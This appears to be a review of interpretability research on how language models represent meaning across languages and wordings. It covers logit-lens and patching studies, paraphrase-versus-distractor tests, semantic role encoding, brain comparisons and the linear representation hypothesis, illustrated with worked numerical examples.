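One account of the shared region is that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no particular language. The other is that this form is biased towards the language that dominates the training data, usually English.

The evidence for an English-leaning space began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which token it is closest to. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama 2 while the model repeated or translated single words in other languages. The closest tokens were English words in the middle layers and switched to the right language in the last layers.

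Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this finding to ordinary text. They hypothesized that a model maps different languages, as well as code and images, into one shared space that can partly be read in the model's dominant language. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From about layer 17 until just before the output, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead passed through states closer to Chinese words.

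The hypothesis doesn't require a dominant language, though. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and the tokens nearest to its middle-layer vectors were mostly meaningless symbols, with no clear language among them. Yet in BLOOM, as in the other models, the vectors of 5,260 English sentences were closer to those of their Chinese translations than to those of unrelated Chinese sentences, especially in the middle layers.

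The logit lens also can't show whether a hidden state is English or language-neutral, because it always decodes the state into a token. A state that represents writing in general would still be closest to some particular word for it. In a model trained mostly on English, that word may well be "write", because the model had to produce it most often during training.

The case for language-neutral concepts draws on learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which features influenced the answer. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness, and the model then expressed the result in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more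 than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Anthropic's researchers also found that English had an advantage at the output, where the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their counterparts in other languages. A language-neutral region with stronger connections to English would explain this result and could also explain the logit lens results.

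A more direct way to find out whether English creates the shared region is to change the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% down to 20%, and trained another model on the other four languages alone. They then broke the models' computations into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages:

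H = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is the share of a feature's activity in each language. H is 1 for a feature equally active in all five languages, 0.43 for one split evenly between two, and 0 for one that responds to a single language. The average H was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The model without any English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

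So English isn't needed for a shared region to form. The evidence that the region represents shared meaning is weaker, because a feature that marks the end of a sentence would also have a high H. Harrasse and colleagues did trace some complete examples and found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers, but the circuits for words such as "the" remained largely language-specific. Four-layer models had no rise and fall, so some depth seems necessary.

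### Moving a concept from one language to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the shared representation. They prompted Llama 2 7B with five example translations followed by a new word to translate. One prompt asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then used activation patching to insert the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

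| Layer of the inserted state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Inserting a state from the early layers changed nothing. From layer 12 on, the inserted state determined the output language, but the model still took the concept "lemon" from the position of the French word. The inserted state didn't determine the concept too until about layer 17.

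Dumas and colleagues could also change the concept without changing the language. They replaced the hidden states at the word to be translated, instead of at the last token of the prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. If they started at any of the first 16 layers, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

This could still work if the model represented a specifically German "book" and knew how to translate it from German into Chinese. To rule that out, the researchers averaged the states for "book" over prompts with five different input languages and five different output languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

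average state = concept + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If the two parts can't be separated, the average is a blend that fits no language, and the translation should get worse. In fact, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. The result held in several other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. The semantic centroids in the previous section, which Acevedo and colleagues built from translations, apply the same idea to whole sentences.

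Part of the improvement may come from resolving ambiguity and preventing copying, rather than from better translation. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and had native speakers examine the outputs. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" on its own, but as "attorney" when it received an average over other languages, which have different words for the two. The average removed the ambiguity, and it also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English instead of translating it as "tower". Both examples still depend on a representation that several languages share.

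Patching rules out a separate set of concepts for each language, but a shared space that leaned towards English would give the same result. In one of Körner and colleagues' comparisons, where the output language was Chinese or Russian, averages that contained no English worked at least as well as states from a prompt entirely in English. We would expect the opposite if the shared space were essentially English. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the English states came from a single prompt format and didn't benefit from averaging over languages.

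These experiments dealt with single words, mostly concrete nouns. Wu and colleagues came closer to ordinary text by adding a steering vector to Llama 3 as it continued Spanish and Chinese passages. They computed the vector from the English words "Good" and "Bad", and it shifted the tone of the text about as effectively as a vector computed from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. But tone is a very coarse aspect of a sentence's meaning.

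### When word order changes as well

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared translations that keep the order of events with translations that reverse it, using 400 causal chains in English and Chinese. A typical chain is "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and its reversed version is "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats".

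The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each chain in Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small Chinese model. They used only chains whose final result the model named correctly in both versions. In most layers, the English chain and its Chinese translation had the highest cosine similarity. In the middle layers, the Chinese chain and its reversed version had the lowest. Translating a chain without changing its order therefore affected the representation less than reversing it within the same language.

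Comparing hidden states at the last token probably exaggerates the effect, because the original chain ends with the aroma and the reversed one with the toaster. Averaging over all tokens would give a fairer comparison. But the choice of token can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the English chains also changes the last event, and those pairs stayed more similar in the middle layers than the Chinese pairs did.

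The model's answers followed the same pattern. It was right about 91% of the time on the original chains in both languages, 88.5% on reversed English and about 77% on reversed Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of result-first sentences in Chinese, which leads the model to treat the first event as the cause. But the Qwen models with 7 billion or more parameters did slightly better on reversed Chinese than on the original order, so the difficulty may mainly affect small models, although Mistral-7B also dropped from 88.5% to 81.5%.

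### Languages with less training data

The match between languages gets worse as training data gets scarcer. In the experiment with novels, Hungarian had the weakest match with English. The researchers also compared English with 12 languages in Qwen3-8B and found that languages with more content on the web had a lower minimum imbalance. The correlation was −0.86 without Chinese and −0.56 with it. They excluded Chinese because they thought the estimate of its web content was far too low, and because a Chinese company's model has probably seen a lot of Chinese text. Excluding it is reasonable, but the stronger correlation is based on only 11 languages, and web content is a rough proxy for training data.

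Körner and colleagues knew how much of EuroLLM's training data was in each language. Patching helped most when the output was English (half of the data for most of training), less when it was Chinese (3–4%), and least when it was Russian (2–3%). They also examined 26 versions of the model saved during training and found that the shared space appeared early. Ordinary translation into and out of languages with less training data improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated between many languages instead of mainly to and from English.

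Some coarse properties do carry over to languages with little data. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes that predict a problem's difficulty transfer well between 21 languages. Probes on early layers transfer best, although probes on deeper layers are more accurate within each language. The best depth for a shared representation therefore depends on the property.

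A model can also give sentences in different languages similar vectors without capturing their meaning. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, averaged the token vectors of 997 sentences in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. In the intermediate layers, the cosine similarity between English and every other language was close to 0.9. This was true even of Guarani (spoken in South America) and Jinghpaw (spoken in Myanmar), which the models handle poorly. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100, Qwen's translations into English scored 36.9 from German but only 5.4 from Guarani and 3.6 from Jinghpaw. Much of the similarity probably comes from the component that all vectors share.

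Sakajo and colleagues compared how the tokens of a sentence lie relative to one another in different languages, which is lost when the tokens' representations are averaged. They linked each sentence's tokens into a tree based on the distances between them, then counted how many tokens they had to add or remove to turn one language's tree into another's. In both models, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were close to English. Guarani, Jinghpaw and Aranese, a variety of Occitan spoken in Spain, were further away.

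Tokenisation may account for much of this gap. In Gemma, the average sentence has 27 tokens in English, 35 in German and 55 in Jinghpaw. Turning a tree of 27 tokens into one of 55 takes at least 28 additions, about half the size of the larger tree, even if their structures otherwise match. The three distant languages also have the most tokens per sentence, and Jinghpaw is highest on both measures.

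Even so, splitting words into many tokens can itself harm the representation. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, although it gave all five languages equal weight. The layers up to layer 3 then had to reassemble the words, which left fewer layers to work out the sentence's meaning.

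## Which weighs more, shared words or shared meaning?

When the two conflict, shared words usually weigh more. A sentence's vector is often closer to that of a sentence with nearly the same words but a different meaning than to that of a paraphrase in different words. Most of the paraphrase and translation experiments above couldn't reveal this, because the only alternatives they included were unrelated sentences.

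### Paraphrases against distractors

Rizwan and colleagues ran the triplet test on every layer of six models. Four are versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), each with and without extra training to follow instructions. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, are embedding models, which have extra training to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each layer's score is its success rate, the share of triplets in which the original and the paraphrase are closest to each other.

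The first set of triplets came from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual statements. For example, the original "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". For each of 5,000 statements, the researchers paired each of five paraphrases with each of the five distractors closest to the statement in wording, which made 125,000 triplets.

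The second set, SugarCrepe++, has 4,752 triplets of image captions. Its distractors keep the subject of the caption and change a detail in one of five ways:

| Edit | Original | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | on the wall | on the ceiling |
| Replace an attribute | open pizza boxes | closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | parked inside of a building | parked outside of a building |
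| Swap two objects | holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake |
| Swap an attribute | opens a fire hydrant and brown colored water is flowing out | opens a brown colored hydrant and water is flowing out |

The paraphrases change far more words than the distractors. For example, the paraphrase of "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", while the distractor replaces only "inside".

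In the Llama and Gemma models, wording skewed the sentence vectors at every depth. Later layers did better than earlier ones but still often failed on SugarCrepe++. Averaging over all tokens generally worked better than using the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. Rizwan and colleagues infer that the reliance on wording comes from the original training on next-word prediction, and that later training only partly corrects it.

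The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor concerns a different person or place. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the edit changed the caption's main object. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who does what or what is inside what. Training for similarity of meaning therefore helps models mainly to detect a change of topic, and less to detect a change in what is said about that topic.

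These triplets were designed to be hard, and "closed pizza boxes" describes nearly the same scene as "open pizza boxes". People would probably still judge the paraphrase closer in most cases, but Rizwan and colleagues did not collect ratings to check. The failures are a problem for anyone who needs the vectors to reflect the changed detail, but less of a problem for someone searching for captions about pizza.

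### How a readable property can be outweighed

A failed triplet doesn't mean that the distinction is missing from the vectors. Suppose a sentence vector has two parts. The first, u, is a list of numbers that represents the content and wording. The second is a single number that represents one property with two values, such as +e for open boxes and −e for closed ones. Then

- the original is (u, e)
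- its paraphrase is (u′, e), because the wording changes and the property doesn't
- the sentence with the opposite meaning is (u, −e), because only the property changes

The paraphrase is |u − u′| away from the original, and the opposite is 2e away. If |u − u′| is 0.6 and e is 0.1, the opposite is only 0.2 away, three times closer than the paraphrase. Yet a probe that uses only the last coordinate classifies every sentence correctly, because that coordinate is positive when the box is open and negative when it is closed.

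The paraphrase is closer than the opposite only when 2e is greater than |u − u′|. Multiplying the last coordinate by 4 would make this true, because the opposite would then be 0.8 away and the paraphrase still 0.6. The vector would contain the same information, but the last coordinate would contribute more to the distance.

*Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025) derives the same condition for cosine similarity. If u and u′ have length 1 and a cosine of ρ, the opposite has a higher cosine with the original than the paraphrase does whenever 2e² < 1 − ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.82, so the condition is met (0.02 < 0.18). The cosine with the original is 0.98 for the opposite and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

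Lin studies how people describe unusual visual experiences, where the difference between "I saw a pattern" and "I imagined a pattern" matters. Lin used a chatbot to write 672 contrasts about seven properties of these experiences, such as certainty, duration and motion, and ran them through three small text encoders. Each contrast had an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor with a different meaning. When the distractor changed only a word or so, the encoder MiniLM never placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the distractor was for four of the properties (duration, motion, location and control over the experience).

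Lin then trained linear probes to read each property from the same vectors and tested them on new wordings about new content. Averaged over the seven properties, the probes were 83.9% accurate for MiniLM and 93.5% for another encoder, MPNet, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 64.0% for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and its motion probe did worse than guessing. So some properties were readable but outweighed, and others may not have been readable. The contrasts follow a few templates, and Lin presents the derivation as an illustration, not an explanation of these encoders' errors.

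The same arithmetic explains why models score higher on tests with unrelated sentences. If an unrelated sentence has a first part at right angles to u, it is at least 1.41 away from the original. The paraphrase is only 0.6 away, so it is closer even if e is 0 and the vectors contain nothing about whether the boxes are open. A model can therefore pick out the right paraphrase from 2,000 sentences and still fail to choose it over a single well-chosen distractor.

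### The weak region in the middle

Rizwan and colleagues' most surprising result was that, when they averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped between about 40% and 60% of the way through the network, then recovered. When they used the last token instead, the rate levelled off or rose only slowly over the same range. Acevedo and colleagues found paraphrases most similar at about this depth, in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3.

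To find out what the middle layers do represent, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to identify the input token at each position of Wikipedia text. Each probe applies a linear transformation to the hidden state and finds the closest entry in the model's embedding matrix. The probes were highly accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy rose somewhat in later layers, then dropped again near the output.

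Wording distorts the similarity between vectors most where individual words are hardest to read. This is possible because the two tests require different things. A probe can identify a word only if a linear transformation can recover it from the hidden state, whereas similar input leading to similar output is enough to give two sentences similar vectors. "Parked inside of a building" and "parked outside of a building" go through nearly the same computation at most positions, so their hidden states can stay close however much the layers have transformed them.

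The middle layers also seemed weaker on standard tasks. Scores on classification, retrieval and rating the similarity of two texts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered near the end, while scores on reranking search results stayed almost flat. Probes that identify which sense of an ambiguous word a text uses also did worse in the middle layers of Gemma. Most models scored highest in one of the last few layers, though not always the very last.

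This conflicts with two earlier findings. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers did best on similar tasks, and they linked this to the low entropy of the token vectors there. Rizwan and colleagues measured the same entropy and found that the weak region is where it reaches its lowest point and starts to rise. But low entropy is unlikely to be the cause, because KaLM, in which attention runs in both directions, has a similar weak region although its entropy hardly changes with depth.

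The conflict with Acevedo and colleagues arises partly because their test uses unrelated comparison sentences, while the triplets use deliberately misleading ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues' standard tasks show the dip without such misleading sentences.

The results also depend on the model. Acevedo and colleagues found their clearest results in DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 50 times as large as Gemma 3 12B. Rizwan and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, and KaLM is a modified version of it. Acevedo and colleagues also found a dip after an early peak in that model, so the two studies largely agree on Gemma. But Llama 3.2's middle layers were also weak in the triplet test, so the pattern is not purely a peculiarity of Gemma.

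Averaging may add to the dip. Rizwan and colleagues' averages include the first token, whose vector can be a thousand times longer than the others in the middle layers. Suppose the first token is (1000, 0, 0) in every sentence, and consider these three:

- the original has six more tokens, each (0, 1, 0)
- the paraphrase has eight more tokens, each (0, 1, 0)
- the distractor has six more tokens, of which five are (0, 1, 0) and one is (0, 0, 1)

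Without the first token, the original and the paraphrase have the same average, but the distractor does not. With it, the averages scaled to length 1 are roughly (1, 0.006, 0) for the original, (1, 0.008, 0) for the paraphrase and (1, 0.005, 0.001) for the distractor. The triplet fails because the distractor is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, at a distance of about 0.0014 compared with 0.0020. The long first vector makes the scaled average depend on the number of tokens, and a minimal edit usually keeps that number the same while a paraphrase changes it.

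This effect could explain why averages dip where last tokens only level off. It can't explain the dips in the probes for words and word senses, because those probes use one token at a time. Acevedo and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using only the last few tokens and cutting off values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th.

A model's training task probably also affects which layers are best. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* reports that shared content is clearest in the middle layers of image models that generate an image piece by piece, and in the final layers of image encoders, which only produce a representation. The embedding models fit this pattern, since their scores on the standard tasks rose sharply towards the end of the network. Running the triplet test on DeepSeek-V3, with the first token left out, would help show which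 of these differences matters most.

### Scoring summaries by similarity

Hidden states' reliance on wording can distort tools that use them to judge text. People use one such tool, BERTScore, to score machine-written summaries. It matches each token in either text with the token in the other whose hidden state has the highest cosine similarity. The average of these cosines over the summary's tokens is the precision P, the average over the other text's tokens is the recall R, and the score is 2PR / (P + R).

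Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with human-written summaries. For each article, a chatbot wrote a distractor that reused the article's words and names but was supposed to be about something else. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the human summary in 64% of cases, with average scores of 0.69 for the distractors and 0.65 for the summaries. This is unsurprising because the formula can match a copied word to the same word in the article, but can only match a summary's new words to similar ones.

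A second tool, BARTScore, scores a summary by the probability that a language model assigns to it. It failed in 20% of cases, so it still depends on shared words, but less than the first tool does.

The 64% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The distractors are far stranger than any summary a system would normally produce, and the human summaries in this dataset are known for using few of the article's words. Some distractors may also have kept part of the article's meaning, because it is hard to reuse its names and phrases without hinting at its subject. A later section covers a related effect that Rizwan and colleagues found in model editing.

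### Who did what to whom

The distractors so far replace words or move them within a caption. Swapping the agent and the patient is a purer test, because it can change the meaning completely without changing any words.

Researchers first studied this in small models, using active and passive sentences. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, compared 1,169 active sentences with their passive versions in an English–German translation model. Many individual numbers in the sentence vectors were strongly correlated between the two versions, but most of this similarity came from shared words and similar positions rather than shared meaning. Strong correlations also appeared when the researchers replaced every word with a random one and kept only the sentence length, and when they kept the words but removed all information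 about their positions.

Guo, Snefjella and Blank (2021), in *Do Artificial Language Models Learn Syntax–Semantics Mappings?*, had already reported that BERT and GPT-2 give more similar vectors to sentences with swapped roles than to an active sentence and its passive paraphrase. They also ran a comparison that holds the structure fixed. For "Anna invited the composer", they used two passive sentences:

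- "The composer was invited by Anna", which has the same meaning
- "Anna was invited by the composer", which has the roles swapped

The paraphrase and the sentence with swapped roles have the same words and the same structure, so only their meaning should make a difference. In both models, the paraphrase was no closer to the original than the sentence with swapped roles was.

Denning and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, extended the work to Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of their 94 base sentences for which the active version with swapped roles was closer than the passive paraphrase, as a 95% confidence interval for the last layer:

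| Model | Parameters | Swapped roles closer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 95–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 88–98% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 77–91% |
| Persimmon | 8 billion | 87–97% |

The main result held in the other layers too, and the ranking of the four versions was the same in all four models. The swapped sentence was closest to the original, followed by the passive paraphrase, the active paraphrase with synonyms ("The attorney rescued the writer"), and the passive sentence with both synonyms and swapped roles. The two versions that keep the original nouns and verb were closer to the original than the two that replace them. Shared words therefore seem to matter most, followed by structure and then roles.

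People ranked the same sentences very differently. They judged the passive paraphrase and the synonym paraphrase about equally similar to the original, and both more similar than either sentence with swapped roles. Keeping the original's words and structure made no clear difference to how similar they judged a sentence with swapped roles. Each person rated only four of these pairs, mixed with five unrelated ones, so they had little chance to work out what the experiment was about and adopt a strategy.

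### Looking for roles inside the model

The first experiment doesn't show whether the vectors lack information about roles or whether other information outweighs it. To find out, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether two sentences have the same agent and patient.

The original four versions would be too easy for this, because a classifier could succeed by using the order of the nouns and the presence of "by". The researchers therefore wrote 1,200 new sentences in 50 sets. Each set describes one person giving something to another in 12 sentence structures, each written twice with the giver and recipient swapped. For example, one set includes "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man" and "The milk was given to the woman by the man".

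The similarity between vectors again depended mainly on sentence structure. The more grammatical features differed between two sentences, the less similar their vectors were, whether or not the man was the giver in both. People still rated sentences with matching roles as more similar, but less consistently than in the first experiment. About 70% of participants did this when the structures differed in one or two features.

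The classifier received the difference between two sentences' vectors. In each round, the researchers trained it on 9,000 pairs from 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on 200 pairs from the other two, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what particular structures look like. They repeated this for all 66 possible choices of the two test structures, at every layer.

Accuracy was often better than the 50% expected from guessing, but mostly below 60%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% on different test structures, and in about a third of the rounds it was no better than guessing. If the classifier had learned a general code for roles, its accuracy wouldn't depend so heavily on the choice of structures.

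So nobody has shown that these models represent roles in a readable form that other information outweighs. But the classifiers were linear, and they used only the hidden state at the full stop, or at a special token that serves the same purpose in BERT. The roles might be easier to read at the nouns or the verb. Earlier studies did find information about roles in hidden states, but mostly in natural text, where plausibility alone often reveals the roles.

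Denning and colleagues found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention. For every attention head, they recorded how much weight the subject, verb and objects of a sentence gave one another, and trained the same kind of classifier on these weights. Several of the 144 heads did well. The best, in layer 11, reached 79%, and its accuracy barely changed with the number of grammatical features that differed. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most structures, whether the agent came first or last.

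This is compatible with the weak results for hidden states, because a head adds only the information it moves, not its attention weights, to the residual stream. A head can therefore distinguish agents from patients without leaving a label that a classifier can easily find at the end of the sentence. Denning and colleagues did not switch off or alter any heads, so we don't know whether BERT's predictions depend on this one. They limited the analysis to BERT because in the other models a word can't attend to words that come after it.

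These results are limited evidence about current models, because the models tested are older and smaller. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and Llama 2 and Persimmon from 2023. The largest has 8 billion parameters, about one eightieth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Denning and colleagues also chose models that had not been trained on human feedback, because they wanted to know what models learn from predicting words alone. They found no sign that the larger models represented roles better, but a comparison of four models from different families is weak evidence about models a hundred times the size.

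### Comparing models with the brain

Brain activity, like similarity ratings, can show how people represent a sentence. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) had 30 people read 108 sentences in a 7-Tesla fMRI scanner, which records finer detail than standard scanners. The sentences form six groups of 18. Each group has a base sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and the other sentences in the group add, replace or swap parts of it.

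For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were. They then checked whether a model gave high similarity to the same pairs. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model they tested had a positive correlation with the brain, which isn't surprising, because sentences from different groups have different words and subjects. The more informative test uses the 918 pairs within the groups, where most of the words are the same. In the brain's language areas, the average correlations for these pairs were:

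| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average result of five models) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between the words | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent and patient | 0.070 |

The first correlation is negative partly because of the study's design. Within a group, the sentences that share the most words often differ the most in who does what, so a model that counts only words tends to rank the pairs the wrong way round. The transformers did better, but they still rated sentences with swapped roles about as similar as sentences with small additions or replacements. The two models with explicit structure rated the swapped sentences as clearly less similar, which matched the brain data better.

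All the correlations are small, and reviewers raised several objections in comments that the journal eLife published with *When word order matters*. One pointed out that other volunteers' ratings of the same sentence pairs had a correlation close to zero with the brain data. If people's judgements of meaning don't match these brain patterns, a model's poor match with them is weak evidence that it misrepresents meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the ratings didn't match because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

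Another reviewer noted that the models with explicit structure matched the visual cortex especially well, so part of their advantage might come from how the sentences look on a screen. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing similarities found in the primary visual cortex. This lowered the transformers' correlations much more than those of the structured models, which makes the visual explanation less likely.

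The same reviewer observed that a transformer, Llama 3, had the best match when the comparison included every pair, and that the result for a graph could change from positive to negative depending on the formula used to compare graphs. The ranking of the models therefore depends on which sentences are compared and how similarity is measured.

The most important objection is that a low correlation doesn't show that transformers lack information about sentence structure. They may have that information, but it may contribute little to the overall similarity. Fodor and colleagues agree, and say that their claim concerns only how the vectors are arranged. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings agreed very closely with people's. They also used GPT-4 to label the agents and patients for their most successful model, so at least one transformer can identify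 who did what to whom well enough for that purpose, even though transformers' sentence vectors seem to underweight this information.

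## Do small edits to meaning move the representation in consistent directions?

Edits of the same kind move the representation in roughly similar directions. A classifier given only the shift can often distinguish negating a sentence from replacing one of its words with a more specific one. But shifts from different kinds of edit overlap, and much of each shift depends on the particular sentence.

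The previous section compared whole vectors, in which wording easily outweighs a small change of meaning. Subtracting the original sentence's vector from the edited sentence's vector removes what the two sentences share and leaves mostly what the edit changed.

### What subtraction removes

The difference vector is the hidden state of the edited sentence minus that of the original, at the same layer and matching position:

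d = h(edited) − h(original)

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The shared topic and sentence structure should cancel, leaving the change from a true statement to a false one.

With left-to-right attention, the two sentences' representations are identical at every position before the edit. At the edited word, the difference between them includes everything that distinguishes "star" from "planet" in any sentence. At the full stop, the difference contains only what attention has carried forward, so researchers often measure it there.

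The cancellation is never perfect. Later layers respond non-linearly to the altered state, so the same edit can have different effects in different sentences. Replacing "star" with "planet" also changes the word's frequency and the model's predictions for what comes next. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effects that vary between pairs, but not those that recur. If the new words are usually rarer than the old ones, the average difference will partly reflect that rarity.

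Adding "not" to a sentence also moves every later token along by one position, which weakens the match between the two sentences. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* therefore uses only affirmative sentences in its pairs and studies negation separately. *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026) keeps the length constant by replacing each token of a word with the filler word "unknown". To get a vector for "red", it subtracts the hidden state for "unknown" from the hidden state for "red" and averages the difference over twelve contexts.

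### What the linear representation hypothesis predicts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It goes back to the finding that "king" minus "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of earlier models. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, stated it precisely in terms of counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept and nothing else. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" are such a pair. For every pair that differs only in this concept, the hypothesis predicts

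h(edited) − h(original) = a · v, with a > 0

All pairs share the direction v, but the amount a can vary. Adding v to a hidden state should also make the model more likely to choose "queen" over "king", without affecting unrelated choices such as whether to capitalise the word.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using pairs of single words and the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. For 26 concepts, the differences between the paired words' vectors aligned much better with a common direction than the differences between random words' vectors did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

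Park and colleagues also showed that ordinary cosines between a model's vectors can be arbitrary. The model's predictions depend only on dot products between hidden states and word vectors, so multiplying the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. But the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. They therefore rescale the space according to how the vocabulary's word vectors vary. After rescaling, most pairs of independent concepts, such as gender and language, were nearly at right angles.

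That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also note that the theory covers only the final layer, although experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle ones. Some concepts don't fit the hypothesis, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent as a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular concept, model, layer and dataset.

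### A worked example

Suppose the same kind of edit to three sentences produces the difference vectors (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 1) and (0, 3, 2). Their mean is (2, 1, 1). The first has a cosine with the mean of

(3·2 + 1·1 + 0·1) / (√10 · √6) = 7 / 7.75 = 0.90

| Difference vector | Cosine with the mean of all three | Cosine with the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| (3, −1, 1) | 0.74 | 0.39 |
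| (0, 3, 2) | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The third vector's cosine of 0.57 with the mean is misleadingly high, because the mean includes that vector. Three equally long vectors at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of 0.58 with their mean. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each vector with the mean of the others. The third edit's vector is nearly at right angles to the mean of the other two.

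A high cosine means that the edits have a common effect on the hidden states, but that effect could come from word frequency or sentence length instead of meaning, and the model may not use the direction. If the cosine is low, most of the shift is specific to the sentence, though there may still be a small consistent part. Suppose every difference combines a shared part of length 1 with an unrelated part of length 3 at right angles to it. Each difference then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shared direction, but in 4,096 dimensions that is still about 20 times the typical size of a cosine between random vectors.

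Averaging the differences can recover the part they share if there are enough examples. Under the same assumptions, two separate averages of 8 differences would have a cosine of about 0.47, and two averages of 500 about 0.98. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found something similar for concept vectors made from contrasting stories. Two vectors made from 8 stories on each side had a cosine of 0.39–0.47, while vectors from two halves of a 1,000-story set had a cosine of at least 0.994. The 8-story vectors still classified new stories quite well, so a vector can classify well even if its direction is inaccurate.

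### Edits that break the grammar

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, applied the method to 150,000 sentence pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, with 1,000 pairs for each of 150 grammatical phenomena. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, such as "Anne hasn't respected herself" and "Anne hasn't respected itself".

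The researchers ran pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, through 104 models and took hidden states from five layers near the end of each sentence. For each pair, they subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's hidden state from the grammatical one's. They then computed the cosine between the differences from separate pairs.

The differences in representation between paired sentences were much more similar within a linguistic phenomenon than between phenomena. Grouping the phenomena into broader categories roughly halved this gap, and using the broadest categories halved it again. Which pairs were similar was also partly consistent across models. For a given English pair, an average of 47% of the closest 1% of other pairs were the same in two models, compared with 41% in Chinese and 14% in Russian.

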